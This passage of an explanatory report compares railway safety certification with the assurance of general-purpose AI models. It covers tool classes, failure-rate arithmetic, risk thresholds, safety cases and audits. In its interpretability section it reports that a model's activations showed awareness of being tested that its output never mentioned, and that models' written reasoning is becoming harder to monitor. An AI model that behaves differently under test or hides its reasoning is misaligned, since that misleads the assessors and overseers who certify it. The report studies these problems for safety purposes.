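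Very little of the British plan concerns driverless trains. The trials it names are in asset management, timetabling and network operations. The planned study of train authorisation looks at AI as a tool for paperwork, for example to help applicants produce evidence or assessors read it. The regulator also intends to report by March 2027 on whether regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under adapted rules) could help.

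In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) regulates the main lines, where many routes must have Positive Train Control, a form of automatic train protection. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) oversees metros and light rail, while state agencies supervise the safety of each system. Lauthier lists the European standards EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 among those that matter for American projects, so a supplier may face the same "not recommended" grade in the United States.

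He considers AI exceptionally difficult to certify to SIL 3 or SIL 4 without many extra controls. He first suggests giving AI only an advisory role under a certified control system. He also recommends freezing the model before it enters service, deciding in advance what change in performance would require a new certification, and using independently developed channels. However, the logic that chooses between the channels then becomes safety-critical and may override the best of them.

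Australia's regulator accredits the operator of a railway, who must manage risks so far as is reasonably practicable. This approach focuses on a particular operation in a particular place, which suited Rio Tinto's AutoHaul. The company could include the remoteness of the line, the crossings and the control room in one safety argument. The approach lets an operator rely on measures other than a detector where they are good enough, but it doesn't make it any easier to prove how often the detector misses people.

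### Is the problem the evidence or the standards?

One explanation for slow approval is that suppliers do not yet have the evidence. The detector in safe.trAIn did not reach its required range, and AutomatedTrain's handbook gives no miss rate. Railways also collect data slowly. According to Lauthier, carmakers can defend their mass-produced cars with data from the whole fleet, whereas trains come in small batches adapted to each site. On this view, regulators are right to wait. Even if CENELEC removed its advice against machine learning, an assessor would still have no good reason to believe that a given detector finds 99% of obstacles at main-line speed.

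The other explanation is that the standards require the wrong kind of evidence. A supplier can provide the readable designs and traceable code they call for without showing that a network detects people. In February 2025, nearly two years into the work on AutomatedTrain, safe.trAIn still listed the lack of a railway safety standard for AI-based perception as a basic problem, along with the lack of established tools and processes. Zeller and Schnitzer likewise describe linking machine learning methods to the railway's requirements as a new challenge. A company may hesitate to pay for thousands of test obstacles when it cannot tell whether an assessor would accept the result.

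Missing evidence looks like a more immediate obstacle than the standards. If the standards were the main obstacle, an authority would probably have rejected a detector with a convincing miss rate because of the rules, but no project described here has got as far as submitting such a figure for approval. The standards make the problem worse by leaving suppliers unsure what evidence to collect. The British guidance and any new European specifications could be a fairly easy way to reduce that uncertainty.

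Depot movements would be a good way to test which explanation is right. At 40 km/h, engineers can stage several hundred independent obstacles within the stopping distance at moderate cost, and the railway can keep most people away from the tracks. A supplier could then ask an authority to approve driverless stabling based on a measured miss rate. If the authority refused, it would have to explain whether the rate was too high or the type of evidence was unacceptable.

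## What carries over to general-purpose AI models?

General-purpose models, such as large language models, are already used in railway engineering to help people write software. The usual checks still work for this use because the output is ordinary code or text that engineers can examine. When the model itself performs a task, railway-style assurance is realistic only if the user restricts the model to that task, because a model released for any purpose has no fixed function or environment and no agreed definition of failure.

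### A language model in the development team

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 on AI and machine learning, including generative AI. The draft's examples include writing code from a plain-language specification and deriving test cases from a requirements document. The new material is guidance and adds no technical requirements. When proposing the amendment, CENELEC said that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical work were still too immature to justify less restrictive provisions.

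CENELEC asked its members for comments by 26 June 2026, and its Serbian member closed voting on 5 June. The amendment is still a draft, with publication planned for April 2027. Countries would then have a year to adopt it.

The draft's most useful clarification is that the list of techniques, which grades machine learning as not recommended, is "not directly applicable to support tools" or to the production of source code. An engineer could therefore ask a language model to draft the code for the SIL 4 movement authority function but, under that grade, would be strongly discouraged from using the model to calculate movement authorities in service.

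The draft also confirms that AI can appear in all three tool classes. Applying the standard's definitions to a language model gives roughly this result:

| Task | Likely class | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Formats minutes of a project meeting | T1 | Nothing to the program |
| Comments on requirements | T2 | Leave a fault undiscovered |
| Writes test cases | T2 | Leave a fault undiscovered |
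| Writes code or application data | T3 | Put a fault into the program |

A model that rewrites requirements, instead of just commenting on them, is closer to T3, since programmers will work from its wording.

A record of successful use can justify relying on a compiler as a T3 tool. This is harder with a language model, because it may produce different output each time it is given the same prompt, and its developer may replace it within months. The practical solution is for engineers to assume nothing about the model's reliability and to treat its code like an unknown programmer's, putting it through every review, analysis and test that the SIL requires.

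This only works if the checks are independent of the model. Suppose a model is coding requirement R1 from the earlier example and omits the condition about unlocked points in 2% of its attempts. A separate tester who overlooks that condition one time in ten would let the mistake through in 0.2% of attempts. If the same model also writes the tests and repeats the omission half the time, the mistake gets through in 1% of attempts. Critical Software's *AI in Railway Software*, a supplier's white paper, promotes generative AI as a way to reduce traceability work and to enforce the independence of roles. Generative AI might help by checking records of who did what, but using the same model in two roles makes them less independent.

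Under CENELEC's draft, teams using cloud-based tools should consider keeping local copies and should record the versions of any models, datasets and outside services. Railway software often lasts longer than the tools used to develop it, but a team that has kept the code and its test evidence can maintain the program without running the original model again.

### Six conditions for railway-style assurance

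Signalling equipment normally meets six conditions that make its assurance possible. The table shows how far a general-purpose model meets them, both as released and when restricted to one job. In the hypothetical job used here, a railway has a language model sort drivers' defect reports into "urgent" and "routine".

| Condition | Model as released | Model that only sorts defect reports |
|---|---|---|
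| Narrow function | No | Yes, if other software enforces it |
| Bounded environment | No | Partly |
| Safe state | Sometimes | Yes: treat the report as urgent |
| Frozen version | Possible, but often not the practice | Yes, if the railway controls updates |
| Countable failures | Only on chosen tests | Yes |
| Independent check | Limited by access and by what anyone can inspect | Yes for results, hardly for the model's internals |

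Ordinary software can restrict a model to the narrow function by rejecting any output except the two permitted words. An instruction in the prompt is not enough, because the model can still produce something else. For unrestricted models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Track circuit designers did not have to consider this kind of misuse, because a track circuit cannot be used for unrelated tasks such as writing malware.

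Ziosi and colleagues also consider the boundaries of these systems an open problem, because companies build the same model into many products. The railway can decide which staff submit reports and about which trains, but a driver can type anything into a text box. The environment is therefore less controlled than a fenced metro line but much more controlled than a public chatbot's.

If the sorting model produces no valid answer, the software can mark the report as urgent, though this may cause an unnecessary inspection. A public chatbot can refuse to answer, which is usually harmless, but not when someone needs first aid. Agents, which are models that carry out actions by themselves, are harder to make safe by stopping them, because an agent that halts halfway through reorganising a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. A safe state also needs a trigger,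 and there is none when the sorting model wrongly outputs "routine", just as a monitor has nothing to check when a detector misses a person.

Publishing a model's parameters makes it easier to meet the condition that the version stays fixed, because a railway can freeze its own copy for as long as it likes. But it also makes the model harder to control, because the developer can no longer withdraw it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that other people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

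If the model runs on the developer's servers, the railway depends on the developer to keep it unchanged. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. The application conditions in a railway safety case serve a similar purpose, but railway engineers rarely deal with changes every few weeks.

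### How often do the best models fail at easy tasks?

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions. They measured how often a model was right on a single try and how often it was right consistently across repeated tries and different versions.

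| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in each family, given four tries | 100% |
| Right consistently within a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models can therefore solve every kind of question in the set, but not every time. Some drop in score is inevitable when a test requires several right answers, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time.

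On a single try, these models fail at two to four times the 1% limit that safe.trAIn set for missed obstacles. When consistency is required, they fail in about 14% of families. But the tasks are very different. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. They also counted every wrong answer, whereas the railway limit excludes false alarms.

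Other differences favour the models. Each question needs only one response, while an agent may need dozens of correct steps in a row. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the job succeeds only about 61% of the time. The benchmark is also too small to support a claim of a 1% failure rate. Even a perfect result across its 136 families would show only, with 95% confidence, that a model fails in fewer than 2.2% of such families.

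Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These results are discouraging for using a general-purpose model to watch the track, though a detector trained for that job could perform quite differently. They matter less for using one to sort written reports.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of inconsistency. A model may answer differently when someone repeats the same prompt, or when someone changes a detail that should not matter. An obstacle detector with fixed parameters normally has only the second problem. Engineers testing the report sorter would have to check for both, by running each report several times and then running reworded versions of it.

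Counting its failures is otherwise straightforward. Suppose drivers submit 200 reports a day, 1% of them urgent, and the model misses 1% of the urgent ones:

200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 missed reports per day

That is one every 50 days, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 80 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The railway would need another safeguard, such as a person who reads the "routine" pile each day. But the steady supply of reports makes testing easy. Drivers would submit 299 urgent reports in about five months, and the railway's archive probably contains thousands.

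No such calculation is possible for everything a general-purpose model might do, because nobody can list all the wrong answers. Deliberate misuse is an especially difficult case, because attackers choose their inputs and keep trying. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the safeguard is not equivalent to the railway target, even though the 99% figure makes it sound that way.

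### How much can an assessor see inside a model?

An assessor can read the code of a conventional program. With a language model, an assessor can read the reasoning the model writes before its answer, or examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how AI models reach their answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent need for tools that inspect activations directly.

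His team used to aim to fully understand how a network works by breaking it down into parts that people can interpret. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with seven colleagues a year earlier, described the same move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind. This makes it unlikely that assessors will soon be able to trace a requirement through a model's parameters as they can through code.

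Partial inspection is already useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in text and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable.

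Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its written output never mentioned this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Such cases are an important problem for any certificate based on testing, because a model that behaves differently during tests gives assessors an unrepresentative sample of its behaviour. Lindsey does not yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary defence.

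### Risk thresholds without a failure rate

Railways begin with a tolerable rate for each hazard. Other industries do much the same, and Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require a company to add safeguards when its model can do something dangerous. These thresholds cover what harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

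*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases about biological weapons such as "meaningful uplift" because they lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability.

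Two state AI laws also define how severe a catastrophe must be without setting a tolerable rate. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The railway's class of catastrophic accidents is similar, but it comes with a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

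To get a number, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that one succeeds, and h is the harm per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs 5 million dollars. The expected harm is 100 million dollars. If a model helps them make 1,500 attempts with a success rate of 3%, the total rises to 225 million, so the model adds 125 million. P can be the product of the success rates of several stages. If an attack has four stages and each succeeds half the time, the attack works in about 6% of cases. Raising each stage's success rate to 60% more than doubles that, to about 13%.

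This is close to the railway method of multiplying a demand rate by a miss rate, and it would let outsiders compare companies. The inputs are the weak point. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. That range spans a factor of ten, as much as a whole SIL band. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and based their threshold on whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of progress.

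Many developers instead assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues compare this with the French transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing one. For railways, the baseline is a human driver or a proven system, both of which change slowly. AI developers may use their own previous model or a competitor's as the baseline. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the last, each increase looks small, but the final risk is 2.6 times the original.

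*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public first set an acceptable failure rate for each type of high-risk AI, and that developers then have to show statistically that their systems meet it. No major jurisdiction has set such a rate. There may be no accident record from which to derive one for tasks such as emergency response, where people used to rely on instinct. The disputes over train drivers show that agreeing on a rate is difficult even for a well-defined task in an industry that records its accidents.

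### Integrity levels for AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the levels in AI companies' safety policies may be a counterpart to SILs. They think industry standards behind those levels would be valuable, despite long-standing reservations about SILs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits. SILs, the companies' levels and AI Assurance Levels measure different things.

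| Scale | What a higher level means | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level | Lower tolerable failure rate and stricter methods | The risk if one function fails |
| AI Safety Level (Anthropic) or Critical Capability Level (Google DeepMind) | Stronger safeguards needed | What the model can do |
| AI Assurance Level | More confidence in an audit's findings | The auditor's access and how little it takes on trust |

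A tool that sorts reports and one that gives medical advice could use the same model, with the same AI Safety Level, yet need very different integrity levels. A high Assurance Level would give a reader better grounds for believing an audit of either tool, including an audit that found serious problems, but it would not make the tool reliable.

Copying the railway's table of techniques would be premature, because AI developers have no service record comparable to that of SIL 4 signalling that would let them link a set of training methods and safeguards to a failure rate.

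### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety cases have found wider support. Britain introduced them for nuclear power in 1965. Since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute and other researchers have outlined safety cases for frontier models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support safety cases for AI but criticise how AI researchers have used them. Most of the AI outlines start with a finished model that is ready for release, then argue that it is safe because tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that tests such as bird strikes are only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company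 has already made.

Their alternative covers development, release and operation. In an example about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, developers would first ask whether they could remove dangerous information from the training data. Since they can't remove all of it, they would train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

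The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. A dangerous failure can go undetected despite complete records, as one did on the Cambrian line, but better records of how a company trained a model would still help an assessor find neglected hazards. They would be weaker evidence than the same records for conventional software, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from the steps in its training.

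### Who would do the checking?

Outsiders already assess frontier models, but mostly on terms set by the companies. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators who see confidential information usually do so under individual contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They propose audits with access to models, training processes and staff. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote such audits, so they have experience but also an interest in the proposal.

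The proposal for AI Assurance Levels describes Level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it for all frontier developers, with Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at Level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Their proposals for reducing auditors' dependence on clients go further than railway accreditation. They include waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and research into other ways of paying for audits. A separate body would supervise the auditors. In some cases, regulators would also receive the full report, whereas MTR's assessor in Hong Kong had no such route to the regulator.

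### Certifying a model and certifying a use

The rail industry's division between generic and specific safety cases would also suit general-purpose models. The developer could document the exact version of the model, its known weaknesses and the conditions for using it. A railway using the model to sort defect reports would still have to show that the model works well enough on that railway's reports, with its prompt, software and staff.

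The developer cannot supply that second part, because it does not know how often urgent reports arrive or who reads the routine ones. A high benchmark score therefore does not certify the report sorter, just as a certified operating system does not certify an obstacle detector. If the railway later used the same model to advise signallers, it would need a new hazard analysis and new tests, though it could reuse the developer's documents.

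Certifying each use is the more practical approach for accidents, but it does not cover misuse. Criminals will not apply for a certificate before using a model to attack a hospital, so the developer has to control that risk before release. Developers also have to control the risks from models they use only internally. Brundage and colleagues point out that these models can cause harm without reaching a customer, so they want auditors to examine the whole company, not just its products.
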